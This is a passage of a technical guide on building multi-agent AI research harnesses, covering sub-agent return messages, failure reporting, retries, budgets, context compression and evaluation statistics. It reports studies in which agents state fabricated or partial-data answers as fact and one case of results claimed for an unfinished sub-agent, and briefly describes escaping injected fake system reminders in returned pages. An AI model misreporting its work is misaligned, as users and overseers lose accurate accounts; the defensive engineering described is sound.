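Open disagreement was rarer and more often justified. Orchestrators questioned or rejected about 3% of all answers but only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct ones. When they rejected a correct answer, they usually had little to judge it by. For example, one sub-agent correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator, gpt-oss-120b, wrote "Subagent is wrong" because it recalled the date as 2022.

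### Two attempted fixes

Stojanovska and colleagues tried two additions to the prompts. The first told agents not to repeat a search in different words. On the book questions, Qwen's share of repeated searches fell from 19.4% to 17.7%, while GPT-5's rose from 4.4% to 6.6%.

The second told sub-agents to report pages they could not open, with their addresses. These are the scores on recent growth rates:

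| Model and set-up | Original prompt | With failure reports |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, optional delegation | 43% | 51% |
| GPT-5, forced delegation | 35% | 44% |
| gpt-oss-120b, optional delegation | 70% | 62% |
| gpt-oss-120b, forced delegation | 73% | 64% |

GPT-5 improved but stayed far below its single-agent score of 89%, and gpt-oss-120b got worse. Each score comes from only 30 questions, and three of the four new scores lie within the 95% confidence interval of the corresponding old score. The results therefore don't show whether failure reports help in general.

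### How far the results carry over

All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may write better task messages. The prompts were much shorter than those developers normally use, and they had no instruction for the orchestrator to pass on the user's exact words. The published versions also don't include the date, and including it might have made a 2026 novel seem more likely. The sub-agent's prompt discouraged searching more strongly than the single agent's.

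Some of the questions may have favoured the single agent. All the books in a question came from the same year, as did all the products in a question. A single agent that has found 2026 for four titles has a strong hint about the fifth, while a sub-agent given only one title has none. Shared years can't explain GPT-5's collapse on growth rates, which differ from country to country.

The items were independent, so they were easy to divide among sub-agents, but five lookups fit easily in one agent's context, so delegation had little benefit. The comparison could come out differently with 500 books.

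Despite these objections, the general finding still holds that delegating a handful of simple lookups doesn't reliably improve accuracy. This fits the near-zero effect that Kim and colleagues found for web browsing. The problem of lost information also remains, because it comes from the design rather than the model. However capable an orchestrator is, it can't respond to a refused page if the sub-agent doesn't report it. But the 54-point loss applies only to GPT-5 with these prompts and limits.

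### What the harness should add

An orchestrator first needs to know whether the sub-agent finished. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes two past faults in Claude Code. Before version 2.1.199, if an API error ended a sub-agent's run, the orchestrator could receive the error text as though it were the sub-agent's findings. Before version 2.1.211, Claude sometimes reported results for a background sub-agent that was still running.

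According to Anthropic, Claude Code now marks a sub-agent's output as partial when the sub-agent reaches its turn limit, and the orchestrator can resume the sub-agent. If a server error or rate limit cuts off a sub-agent that the orchestrator is waiting for, the orchestrator receives any text the sub-agent has written, with a note that the sub-agent did not finish. If the sub-agent has written nothing, the call fails with an error.

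The research system in *ArcticSwarm* (2026) also marks a sub-agent as failed when it runs out of turns. Near the end of a run, the harness answers further search calls with an error message that includes an instruction to publish the findings so far. A sub-agent that has found three of the four dates it was asked for can still return those three.

The harness also has the full trace, so it can report failed calls itself. After a sub-agent stops, a few lines of code can collect every `open_url` call that returned an error and add the addresses and error codes to the return message, whether or not the sub-agent mentioned them. Stojanovska and colleagues tested only an instruction to the sub-agent, so the automatic version remains untested on their questions.

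Return messages can also carry text from malicious pages. Claude Code therefore adds a header to each message stating that any instructions or approvals inside it don't come from the user. It also scans the message for text that imitates the harness, such as a fake system reminder, and adds a backslash to that text so that the orchestrator reads it as ordinary text. The scan doesn't check whether the content is malicious or true, so a false year for Katabasis passes through unchanged.

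### A return message for one book

The task message for The Book Thief in the previous section asked for a year, an address and the sentence or catalogue entry that gives the year. A good reply might look like this. The catalogue entry and the refused page are invented, and the capital letters stand for real addresses:

```
STATUS: Finished. Used 5 of 6 searches and page openings.

ANSWER: 2005, first Australian edition.

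EVIDENCE: ADDRESS 3, library catalogue, page opened. The entry
reads "Sydney: Picador, 2005".

OTHER YEAR: 2006, first American edition. ADDRESS 1, bookshop,
search excerpt only.

FAILED: ADDRESS 4, the Australian publisher's page, refused the
request (403).

NOT CHECKED: Whether an edition came out anywhere before 2005.

CONFIDENCE: High for 2005. Medium for 2006, because I did not open
the page.
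```

If the orchestrator recalls the year as 2006, this message shows where that year comes from. It also gives the orchestrator a reason not to send another sub-agent to the publisher's page. At about 75 words, the message takes up far less context than the pages it is based on.

The message format in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) also includes evidence. A sub-agent sends a status, a request and the key tool outputs that support the request.

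A sub-agent in this system can also pause before it finishes if the task is unclear or a tool is missing, and ask the orchestrator to change its goal, context, tools or budget. It then continues, keeping everything it has already read. On three sets of long tasks, the system's success rate averaged 9.1% higher than the best alternative's. The sub-agent assigned The Calamity Club could have paused to report that it was finding a novel instead of a film.

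### Failures the sub-agent doesn't notice

The FAILED line covers only problems the sub-agent recognises. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that about 75% of failures produced no error signal. Users could find these failures only by inspecting the output.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four single agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and a small web server, and made one tool fail in each run. In 17.3% of 2,100 such runs, the agent stated a wrong or unsupported answer as fact.

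The kind of failure mattered more than the model. Agents gave a false answer in 15.3% of runs when a tool denied permission, a problem they usually reported, and in 38.3% of runs when a tool returned only part of the data. One agent received half the rows of a revenue table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total instead of the correct $48,750.

An instruction never to invent values reduced false answers overall from 17.3% to 13.7%. It didn't help when the data was partial (the rate went from 38% to 40%), since an agent that doesn't realise rows are missing has no reason to think it is inventing anything.

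Kaynar and colleagues had more success with a monitor that combined a stronger model with checks written in code:

1. For tasks that ask for a sum, average or count, the program recalculates it from the rows the agent received.
2. If none of the main values in the answer appears in any tool output, the program sends the answer back for correction.
3. If the answer contains no value to check, the program asks the agent to restate it.

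With the full monitor, false answers fell to 10.8% and correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%. When the agent received partial data, false answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a sum of half the rows is consistent with the rows the agent received.

A harness can run similar checks on a return message, since it has the sub-agent's trace. It can confirm that the sub-agent opened the address, that the quoted entry appears on the page and that the year appears in the entry. It can also add a warning if `open_url` cut the page short. For The Lord of the Rings, a page cut off before the last volume could support the year 1954, but the answer would still be incomplete.

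### Confidence

Models often sound sure of wrong answers, so "high" in the example above means little unless someone has checked how often answers with that label are correct. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, cite earlier work that found untrained models' confidence reports unreliable. They trained agents to attach a probability to each answer.

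The aim was calibration. If *c* is the stated confidence, then

*P*(answer is correct | *c* = *p*) ≈ *p*,

so about 80% of the answers marked 0.8 should be correct. Part of the training reward was 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 earned 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. The same answer with a confidence of 0.3 earned 0.91, so the model gained by admitting doubt.

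Fan and colleagues tested a pair of agents in which the first answered part of a question and the second used its report to finish. When trained only to answer correctly, the pair averaged 47.5% on three sets of questions, below the 50.5% of a single agent with the same kind of training. Adding a calibrated confidence score to the report raised the pair's accuracy above both figures. The second agent was also trained to use the score, so the result doesn't show that an orchestrator without that training would benefit from one.

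Developers who can't train their models can still use the reasons a sub-agent gives for its confidence. The harness can check reasons such as "page opened" and "search excerpt only" against the trace. A developer can also test the sub-agent on 100 books with known dates and count how many answers marked "high" are correct.

### Long results in files

Return messages can fill the orchestrator's context if there are enough of them. For 500 books, messages of 150 tokens per book would add 75,000 tokens. If 25 sub-agents each handle 20 books, they can save the details to files and return something like this instead (the numbers are invented):

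```
20 books: 18 confirmed, 1 not confirmed (row 4), 1 with
conflicting years (row 11). Details in results_07.csv.
```

Twenty-five such messages of about 50 tokens each add 1,250 tokens. The orchestrator can open the files and read only the rows with problems. The harness should check that each file exists and has 20 rows before passing on the message.

In *Insights Generator* (2026), a system that analyses agents' traces, sub-agents return compact summaries and write the full evidence to a separate file that the orchestrator can read.

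Claude Code keeps sub-agents' transcripts in separate files, for 30 days by default. A developer can use them to trace an error, such as a wrong year, to its source, but they are too long for the orchestrator to read routinely.

Information can also be lost in the last step, when the orchestrator may summarise a sub-agent's message for the user. Anthropic suggests an explicit instruction to preserve the sub-agent's output word for word if the user needs it. The tokens saved by using files can be calculated, but none of these sources compares accuracy with and without files, so the effect on the answers is unknown.

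### A separate pass for citations

In a long report, the orchestrator combines findings from many messages and can easily attach a source to the wrong claim. Anthropic's research system leaves citations to another agent, which works after the report is finished. The wiki jc-aiwiki summarises the prompts that Anthropic published for it:

- Sub-agents report facts together with any concerns about the sources, such as speculation, marketing language or selective data.
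- The lead agent writes the report without citations.
- The citation agent receives the report and adds citations for the main claims, without changing anything else.

The system then removes the citations and compares the text with the original. If even a space is different, it rejects the result.

This comparison prevents the citation agent from rewriting the report, but it doesn't show that a cited page supports the claim next to it. The citation agent also can't correct a false claim and can only leave it uncited. It would be useful for the agent to list the claims for which it found no source, so that the orchestrator could check or delete them. Anthropic's published gain of 90.2% is for the whole research system, so the contribution of the citation pass is unknown.

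*REPORT-OPS* (2026) tested a related measure in a system that writes reports about high-performance computers, using fixed rules to check claims against the collected evidence. The check raised the precision of claim support from about 41% to 90%. However, a report with well-supported claims can still be incomplete, and the share of reports that passed the overall quality test did not improve (68.6% with the check and 70.4% without it).

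For the five books, a citation pass would be unnecessary, because each year already comes with its address.

### When agents disagree

Suppose one sub-agent returns 2005 for The Book Thief and another returns 2006. The orchestrator could launch three more and take a vote, but the new sub-agents would probably find the same American bookshop sites, so the vote might not show which year is right.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed debates in which several agents saw one another's answers and could revise their own. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. The main difference was whether the group recovered. Agents held on to a mistaken view of the question in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones.

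Increasing the group from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures, and larger groups more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Adding retrieval helped much more, reducing the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on questions that required several linked facts. These agents were equals and used open models, so the figures may not apply to an orchestrator with sub-agents. They are still a good reason to settle a dispute by opening a page instead of counting votes.

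An agent that checks other agents' work can also make mistakes. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) studied agents that answer questions from databases and documents. The verifier approved 87% of the wrong answers from models that already investigated thoroughly on their own. With the model Astra, it instead rejected usable evidence until the system gave up on 15.5% of the tasks in one benchmark.

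For the five books, the orchestrator's base prompt could include these rules:

```
1. If your memory conflicts with a year that a sub-agent found on
   an opened page, use the year on the page.
2. If the page is about a different work, correct the task and
   send it again with the user's exact words.
3. If you doubt an answer, ask the same sub-agent one specific
   question. Do not send the same task to a new one.
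4. If two pages disagree, check whether they describe different
   editions. If they still disagree, give the user both years and
   both addresses.
```

Nobody has tested these four rules together. The first would have kept the correct year for A Gathering of Shadows, and the second would have caught the song's year. A simpler rule of always accepting the sub-agent's answer would have let the song's year through. Stojanovska and colleagues also point out that sub-agents make mistakes when several books share a title.

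Two sub-agents can return answers that look contradictory but are both right. If one gives 1954 as the publication year of *The Lord of the Rings* and another gives 1955, they may have found different volumes. The orchestrator should tell the user that the first two volumes came out in 1954 and the third in 1955. *ClawArena-Team* (2026), a benchmark for managing sub-agents, scores only the combined answer, so an orchestrator can fail even when it accurately passes on correct reports.

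## Setting limits and recovering from errors over a long run

If each step of a 100-step run succeeds 99% of the time and no error is repaired, the whole run succeeds only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). If the agent or the harness notices every failure and repeats the step once, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens once in 10,000 times. The run then succeeds 99% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.99). Similarly, if five sub-agents each find the right date for their book 95% of the time, all five dates are right 77% of the time.

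These figures assume that errors are independent, and the retry figure also assumes that the system notices every failure. If it notices only half of them, each step succeeds with probability 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.99495, and the run succeeds 60% of the time. A refused page is easy to notice, but the American date for The Book Thief is hard to catch because it comes from a real page about the right book.

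Retries and successive steps are often not independent. If a site blocks all automated visitors, a second attempt fails for the same reason as the first. Errors can also cause more errors. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and the knowledge for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. Accuracy per step still fell as the task went on, and models made more mistakes when their context already contained some. Larger models had the same problem, though reasoning before answering reduced it.

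*LEAD* (2026), a study of long puzzles and algorithmic tasks, found that splitting up the task was necessary for stability, but that completely isolating the steps made mistakes permanent. Giving every step to a new agent with no history keeps old mistakes out of view, but later agents then lack the information to notice them.

### Limits in the prompt and in the harness

Early versions of Anthropic's research system launched 50 sub-agents for simple queries and searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. When Anthropic's engineers watched agents work step by step, they also saw some continue after they had enough results. They added effort rules to the lead agent's prompt:

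| Kind of question | Agents | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact-finding | 1 | 3 to 10 |
| Direct comparison | 2 to 4 sub-agents | 10 to 15 each |
| Complex research | More than 10 sub-agents with separate responsibilities | No figure given |

Anthropic says that the rules help prevent overinvestment in simple queries, but gives no before-and-after figures. The rules also depend on the lead agent classifying the question correctly. Willison quotes a passage of the prompt that instructs the lead agent to start several sub-agents in parallel, typically three, unless the query is "straightforward". If the agent mistakes the five books for complex research, the rules allow it to start more than ten.

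The harness therefore needs limits of its own:

| Limit | What the prompt can do | What the harness can do |
|---|---|---|
| Searches and pages | Give a number in the task message | Count the calls and refuse any above the limit |
| Number of sub-agents | Give effort rules | Refuse further launch calls |
| Depth | Tell sub-agents not to delegate | Leave out their launch tool |
| Tokens | Ask for short searches and answers | Add up all agents' use and stop at a total |
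| Time | Little, since the model has no clock | Set a deadline for each sub-agent and for the run |

The system as a whole needs a limit, as does each agent, because every launch adds to the total. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*, by Feng and colleagues, lets sub-agents pause and ask for changes, and it sets both limits. On its research questions, the whole system gets 300 steps and at most 10 sub-agents, and each sub-agent gets 30 steps unless the orchestrator grants more.

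An agent that can't see its limit can't plan around it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a "Budget Tracker" that gives the agent advice on spending at the start, then adds the used and remaining calls for each tool at every round. For the five books, the harness could add a line like this after each result (the numbers are invented):

```
BUDGET: search 11 used, 4 left. open_url 6 used, 4 left.
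Books still without a year: Katabasis.
```

Adding the line at the end of the context leaves the cached text before it unchanged. The harness should also reserve one model call for the answer. If the budget runs out while the agent is still looking for Katabasis, the user should get the other four years and a note that the fifth is missing.

### Retrying, changing course and stopping

After a failed call, the harness can follow these rules:

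```
if the call may have changed something:
    find out whether it took effect before repeating it
else if the cause is temporary:
    wait and repeat, up to a fixed number of times
    if it still fails, show the model the error
else:
    show the model the error

if the model writes the same call a third time:
    refuse it and tell the model to try something else
if the budget is nearly used up:
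    ask for an answer with the gaps marked
```

Overloaded servers, timeouts and dropped connections are temporary, and the model can do nothing about them. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code's own requests to the model fail in these ways, it retries up to 10 times before it shows an error. It uses exponential backoff, waiting longer after each failure. If the first wait were one second and the wait doubled each time, ten waits would total 1,023 seconds, or about 17 minutes, so a search tool needs fewer retries or a maximum wait.

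Other failures will recur no matter how long the harness waits. Claude Code reports an invalid security certificate immediately, though versions before 2.1.199 used up all their retries first. If a request is too long for the context window, Claude Code reduces the space reserved for the reply and tries again. If that isn't enough, it shortens the conversation.

The harness should show the model errors that call for a decision, such as a refused page or an invalid argument. Anthropic found that telling an agent that a tool is failing and letting it adapt works "surprisingly well". The error message should include any retries the harness has already made. Otherwise, retries at different levels multiply. Suppose the harness tries each call four times, each sub-agent makes the call three times, and the orchestrator launches two sub-agents for the same book. A dead site then gets 4 × 3 × 2 =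 24 requests.

The harness can catch exact repetition by comparing each tool call's name and arguments with those of earlier calls. This misses reworded searches, such as "Katabasis publication date" after "Katabasis release year". A looser check would count how many searches in a row returned no new URLs. After three, the harness could suggest another kind of source, such as a library catalogue, and after three more it could tell the agent to report what it couldn't find.

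A sub-agent can also hang without producing an error. Claude Code warns the user when a request has received no data for 20 seconds, or 45 behind some gateways, and its default request timeout is 10 minutes. These limits catch connections that stop sending data, but catching a sub-agent that keeps opening useless pages requires a deadline for its whole task. When the deadline passes, the harness should ask the sub-agent for its findings so far. If it doesn't answer, the harness should mark the book as unfinished and continue with the others.

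### Paused turns and checkpoints

A run can stop even though nothing has failed. When Anthropic's servers run the search tool, they may pause a long turn and return the stop reason `pause_turn`. A harness that treats this pause as the end of the run could give the user an incomplete answer, such as two dates instead of five.

According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, the developer continues by sending the paused response back unchanged, with the same tools. A turn can pause more than once, and each continuation contains only new text, so the harness has to keep every part in order:

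```python
for attempt in range(10):
    response = send(messages, tools)
    messages.append(response)
    if response.stop_reason != "pause_turn":
        break
```

Anthropic recommends a limit but gives no number, so the limit of ten is an example. If the turn is still paused when the limit is reached, the harness should report the run as unfinished.

When the harness itself crashes, it needs a checkpoint, a saved copy of the run from which it can continue. Suppose each step has a probability *p* of finishing without a crash, and a crash sends the run back to the beginning. The expected number of steps needed to complete *n* in a row is

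(*p*⁻ⁿ − 1) / (1 − *p*).

For *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, the expected number of steps is 173. For *n* = 500, it is about 15,100. With a checkpoint after every step, the expected number is *n* / *p*, which is 101 for *n* = 100 and 505 for *n* = 500.

A checkpoint should contain the context, the results of finished sub-agents, any calls still waiting for a result, and the budget used so far. If the budget used is not saved, the agent restarts with a full budget after every crash. For the loop over 500 books, saving `answers` to a file after each book would be enough.

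After an error, Anthropic's research system resumes from the point where it occurred, because restarts are expensive and frustrate users. Software updates can also disrupt a run, since a new prompt or tool may not work with a run that began with the old one. Anthropic therefore keeps both versions running and gradually moves traffic to the new one.

### Actions that must not happen twice

Repeating a search does little harm, but retrying an email could send it twice. Suppose the user also wants the five dates sent to a colleague. If the connection breaks after the harness sends the email but before the confirmation arrives, the failure looks the same as if the email had never gone out.

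The usual protection against repeating an action is an idempotency key, an identifier that the harness attaches to the action. If the service has already handled that key, it returns the first result and does nothing else. The key should identify the intended action, such as "send the dates to this colleague in this run". A key based on the tool call's identifier fails if the model writes the call again, because the new call has a new identifier.

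If a service doesn't support such keys, the harness can write "about to send" in its log before the call and "sent" after it. If only the first entry is there after a crash, the harness should check the sent-mail folder before doing anything else. If that doesn't show whether the email was sent, it should ask the user.

### When the context fills up

A long run can fill the context window even if every step succeeds. The harness can then drop the oldest text, replace it with a summary, or start a new agent with notes on the work so far.

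In *ReSum*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested summaries on web research. When an agent approached its limit of 32,000 tokens, the harness had a second model summarise the history. The agent then continued with only the user's question and the summary in its context. They compared this with a plain ReAct-style loop that kept everything until its context was full, and with a version that kept only the latest 22,000 tokens. All three versions could make up to 60 tool calls.

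| Agent and test | Plain loop | Recent text only | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor-7B, GAIA | 31.7% | 33.0% | 40.5% |
| WebSailor-7B, BrowseComp | 5.7% | 5.2% | 9.0% |
| WebSailor-30B, GAIA | 45.0% | 40.1% | 47.3% |
| WebSailor-30B, BrowseComp | 12.8% | 10.3% | 16.0% |

Across three agents and three tests, summaries raised scores by an average of 4.5 points over the plain loop. Wu and colleagues had trained the summariser for this job. When the summariser was the same model without that training, WebSailor-30B scored 12.2% on BrowseComp, slightly below the plain loop, so poor summaries can cancel the benefit of being able to continue.

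A larger context reduces the need for summaries. Summaries raised another agent's BrowseComp score from 27.7% to 34.5% with a 32,000-token context limit, but only from 42.2% to 44.5% with a 128,000-token limit. The plain loop with the largest context also scored higher than the loop with summaries and the smallest context, although the plain loop was allowed three times as many tool calls.

Summaries did worse when agents could easily look things up again. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (Min, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used 147 tasks from AppWorld, where agents operate simulated apps. Dropping the oldest text worked as well as summarising, or slightly better, at limits of 16,000, 8,000 and 4,000 tokens. Summarising did better only at the tightest limit, by 72.8% to 42.2%. Keeping the full history always worked better than either method.

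Min and colleagues found that agents working from summaries lost track of where they were in the task. After a summary, they made more calls that the apps rejected and repeated more of their earlier calls. They also often failed to stop when a run should end. With a 2,000-token limit, agents stopped at that point in 44.6% of samples when they had a summary, compared with 77.2% when they had only the recent text. Repeated calls are another reason to protect actions such as sending email, since an agent may forget that it has already sent one.

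In another test, Min and colleagues compared an agent's likely next action when it worked from a summary with its likely next action when it had the full history. The two were closer when the agent saw an older summary followed by the newest steps word for word than when it saw a new summary that included those steps. A harness should therefore summarise the older steps and leave the last few as they are.

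A developer can also improve the instructions for the summariser. Kang, Chen and colleagues (*ACON*, 2025) ran tasks with and without compression and collected the ones that failed only with compression. A language model compared the two contexts, identified what the summary had lost and rewrote the instructions. A second round used successful runs to cut information that the agent hadn't used. The method reduced the largest context in a run by 26% to 54% and did better than earlier compression methods.

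Notes outside the context are safer for facts that the agent must not lose. Anthropic's agents summarise each finished phase of work and store the essentials in an external memory. For the five books, the notes might look like this (the searches and the refused page are invented, and the capital letters stand for real addresses):

```
DONE
To Kill a Mockingbird: 1960. ADDRESS 1
The Hobbit: 1937. ADDRESS 2
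The Lord of the Rings: 1954 (two volumes), 1955 (third). ADDRESS 3

TRIED WITHOUT SUCCESS
"Katabasis release year": results about the Greek underworld
ADDRESS 4: refused (403)

STILL TO DO
Katabasis, The Book Thief. Then write the answer and stop.

ACTIONS TAKEN OUTSIDE THIS RUN
None
```

The harness can fill in most of the notes from the trace, so they don't depend on the model's memory. The last lines list what remains to be done and how the agent can tell that it has finished. Agents in Min and colleagues' tests often failed to recognise when they had finished.

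If the context is full of failed searches, the harness can give the notes to a fresh agent. Anthropic's system does this near the context limit. The fresh agent starts without the earlier mistakes in its context, and in Sinha and colleagues' tests, such mistakes led to new ones. But it will probably trust whatever is in the notes, so each date needs a web address where the agent can check it.

### Waiting for sub-agents or steering them

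In 2025, Anthropic's lead agent waited for each group of sub-agents to finish before doing anything else. This made coordination simpler, but the lead agent couldn't correct a sub-agent while it was working, and one slow search could delay the whole system.

*Orchestra-o1* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also runs sub-agents in rounds. Each round takes as long as its slowest sub-agent, plus some time for coordination. In an invented example, four sub-agents take 60, 70, 75 and 80 seconds and a fifth takes 600. Run one after another, they would take 885 seconds. Run in parallel, they take 600, and the orchestrator spends the last 520 waiting only for the fifth. With a deadline of 120 seconds, it could continue with four answers and decide what to do about the fifth sub-agent's task.

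Steering would let the orchestrator act before the deadline. Feng and colleagues show why waiting until then is often too slow. Suppose a sub-agent runs for *H* steps, a problem is equally likely to arise at any step, and the orchestrator can respond only at the end. The chance that it responds within *d* steps of the problem is then at most *d* / *H*. With 30 steps and a three-step window, the chance is at most 10%.

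In one system, a sub-agent can pause at any step and ask for a change by calling `revise`. The orchestrator then makes a change or stops the sub-agent, and the harness records any change in the sub-agent's history.

Feng and colleagues tested this on GAIA and on 128 tasks from GAIA2, a larger benchmark with simulated apps, where messages and changed instructions can arrive during a task. They used Gemini 3 Flash as the orchestrator and each of three models in turn for the sub-agents. AOrchestra, shown in the table, can change its plan only after a sub-agent finishes.

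| Sub-agent model | GAIA: single agent | GAIA: AOrchestra | GAIA: steering | GAIA2: single agent | GAIA2: AOrchestra | GAIA2: steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 63.6% | 60.0% | 71.5% | 33.6% | 39.8% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 69.1% | 76.4% | 78.2% | 46.9% | 39.8% | 53.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.7% | 75.2% | 77.6% | 44.5% | 43.0% | 55.5% |

Steering's gains on GAIA2 are convincing, at 7 to 11 points over the best alternative for each model. Its gains on GAIA are less convincing because, with Gemini 3 Flash, it leads AOrchestra by only three questions out of 165. Ruan and colleagues also reported 80.0% for AOrchestra with the same model, which is higher than steering's score here. Steering seems to help most when the task changes during the run, unlike a task such as finding the release years of five books.

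When Feng and colleagues took away a tool in the middle of a run, sub-agents that could ask for help recovered 92% of the time, with an average delay of 1.67 steps. When the orchestrator instead checked on sub-agents every 5, 10 or 20 steps, more frequent checks made recovery faster but cost more. Across the GAIA2 tasks, frequent checks could also lower the success rate by interrupting work that was going well.

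Preventing changes to the task lowered the GAIA2 score by 10.2 points, more than any other single restriction. Preventing changes to the background, tools or step limit each lowered it by 6.3 to 7.8 points. Messages between agents made up about a third of the cost on GAIA and 9% on GAIA2. With DeepSeek-V3.2 sub-agents, the system was still 11% cheaper than AOrchestra on GAIA and 40% cheaper on GAIA2, because it spent less on the work itself.

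The requests for help also served as training data, since a request for a missing tool or a clearer task often points to a mistake in the original delegation. After training that included this feedback, the small model Qwen3.5-9B, acting as the orchestrator, improved from 67.5% to 77.9% on GAIA and from 29.7% to 49.2% on GAIA2. Part of the gain came from first training it to imitate a stronger orchestrator.

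One published run shows the main weakness of relying on sub-agents to ask for help, which is that they may ask late. The task was to find Greenland's estimated population in 2020, according to Wikipedia as of January 1, 2021. The sub-agent could search and read pages, but it kept finding newer figures. It made more than 20 searches before asking, on its 27th action, for access to old versions of the article. The orchestrator gave it a new step limit, a tool for running code, and an example of how to query Wikipedia's page history. The sub-agent's next call found the figure, 56,081.

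A sub-agent can ask for help almost at once when a tool is missing, because the error is obvious. An unproductive search is harder to recognize because it looks like any other search, and this sub-agent had nearly reached the default limit of 30 steps when it asked for help. If the harness had required a progress report after six searches without useful new evidence, the orchestrator could have stepped in about 20 calls earlier.

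## Testing the system and choosing what to repair

The Greenland run produced the right figure, so a test that checked only final answers would count the run as a success and miss more than 20 wasted searches.

### Judging one run

A developer can judge a run by its answer, its sources, its cost and its trace. For the five books, checking the answer requires a key that accepts "1954 and 1955" for The Lord of the Rings. Checking the sources means confirming that the agent opened each page it cites and that the page gives the year. Cost is best measured per correct answer, because a run can be cheap and still get two books wrong.

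An agent can give the right answer after a bad run. Suppose it writes from memory that The Hobbit was published in 1937 and cites the URL of a search result it never opened. The year is right, and the page may confirm it, but the same method will produce a wrong year for a book that came out after the model's training. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) also found failures in runs that had completed their tasks.

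Two good runs can also look quite different. One agent may write five searches at once and open publishers' pages, while another works through the list using a library catalogue. A test that compares each trace with a fixed sequence of expected calls would fail one of them. It is safer to check conditions that any good run should meet:

```
for each book:
    the year is one that the key accepts
    the cited address appears in a successful open_url call
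    the text of that page contains the year
for the whole run:
    calls, tokens and sub-agents are within the budget
    no call exactly repeats an earlier successful one
```

### Checking a model judge against people

Developers usually have another model grade long reports, because code can check a simple answer, such as the year a book was published, but not a ten-page report. In its 2025 article about its research system, Anthropic describes a judge that scored each report for factual accuracy, citations, completeness, quality of sources and efficient use of tools. The automatic tests missed that early agents preferred content farms to better sources that ranked lower in search results, but people noticed it.

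A judge's rate of agreement with people can be misleading. If 90 of 100 answers are right and the judge approves all 100, it agrees with a human grader 90% of the time without having detected a single error. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each label. In this example both are 0.9, so κ is 0.

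Cemri and colleagues used OpenAI's o1 to label failures in traces. Its labels matched the human labels 94% of the time, with a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of 0.77. These figures imply that about 74% agreement would be expected by chance, because any one kind of failure is absent from most traces. The human annotators reached a kappa of 0.88 among themselves. A kappa of 0.77 is good enough for counting failures across hundreds of runs, but a developer should still read the trace before changing anything because of one label.

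Scores from different judges are hard to compare. *BrowseMaster* (2025) used one judge model for BrowseComp and another for GAIA, tested a random sample of 200 BrowseComp questions to reduce the number of searches, and took some competitors' scores from their own papers.

### How many questions it takes

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, repaired the harness of a research agent. On 60 GAIA questions that they had kept out of the repair process, GPT-5 mini's score rose from 43.3% to 61.7%, or from 26 right answers to 37. With *n* questions and scores *p*₁ and *p*₂, the 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly

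(*p*₂ − *p*₁) ± 1.96 √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*].

Here that is 0.183 ± 1.96 √(0.00409 + 0.00394) = 0.183 ± 0.176. The true gain could be anything from 1 point to 36.

This calculation is pessimistic because it treats the two scores as if they came from different questions, when both harnesses answered the same 60. As a hypothetical example, if the new harness alone solved 14 questions and the old one alone solved 3, a paired calculation would narrow the interval to 6–31 points. The scores are also averages over three runs, which reduces the randomness between runs but adds no new questions.

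Chen and colleagues report p-values as low as 0.00024 for their comparisons with other methods. That equals 0.5¹², the chance of winning 12 coin tosses in a row, which is consistent with their method winning all three runs on each of four benchmarks. This is good evidence that the repairs helped on these tests, but it doesn't show by how much.

Detecting a small improvement takes far more questions than detecting a large one. If a new prompt raises accuracy from 75% to 80%, it takes about 530 questions per version to shrink the margin of error on the difference to 5 points, and about 1,090 per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Anthropic began with about 20 queries because early prompt changes could raise success from 30% to 80%, a jump large enough to detect even with a margin of 27 points.

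The questions used for tuning should not be the ones used for the final score. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) splits a 120-question sample of BrowseComp in half for this reason. A developer testing the five-book agent could tune it on 100 books and keep another 500 for the final test, including enough recent ones that the agent can't score well from memory alone.

### BrowseComp, GAIA and BU Bench

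BrowseComp has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find and easy to check. The question writers confirmed that ChatGPT and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research could not solve them. The benchmark measures persistence in finding one obscure fact, so a high score is weak evidence that an agent can write a balanced report or complete a long list.

The scores below come from the models' developers, by way of R&D World (2026), OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) and the leaderboard in LLM Reference's *BrowseComp*.

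| Model | Standard set-up | Several agents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 92.1% | Not given |
| LongCat-2.5 | 91.9% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.3% | 88.5% |

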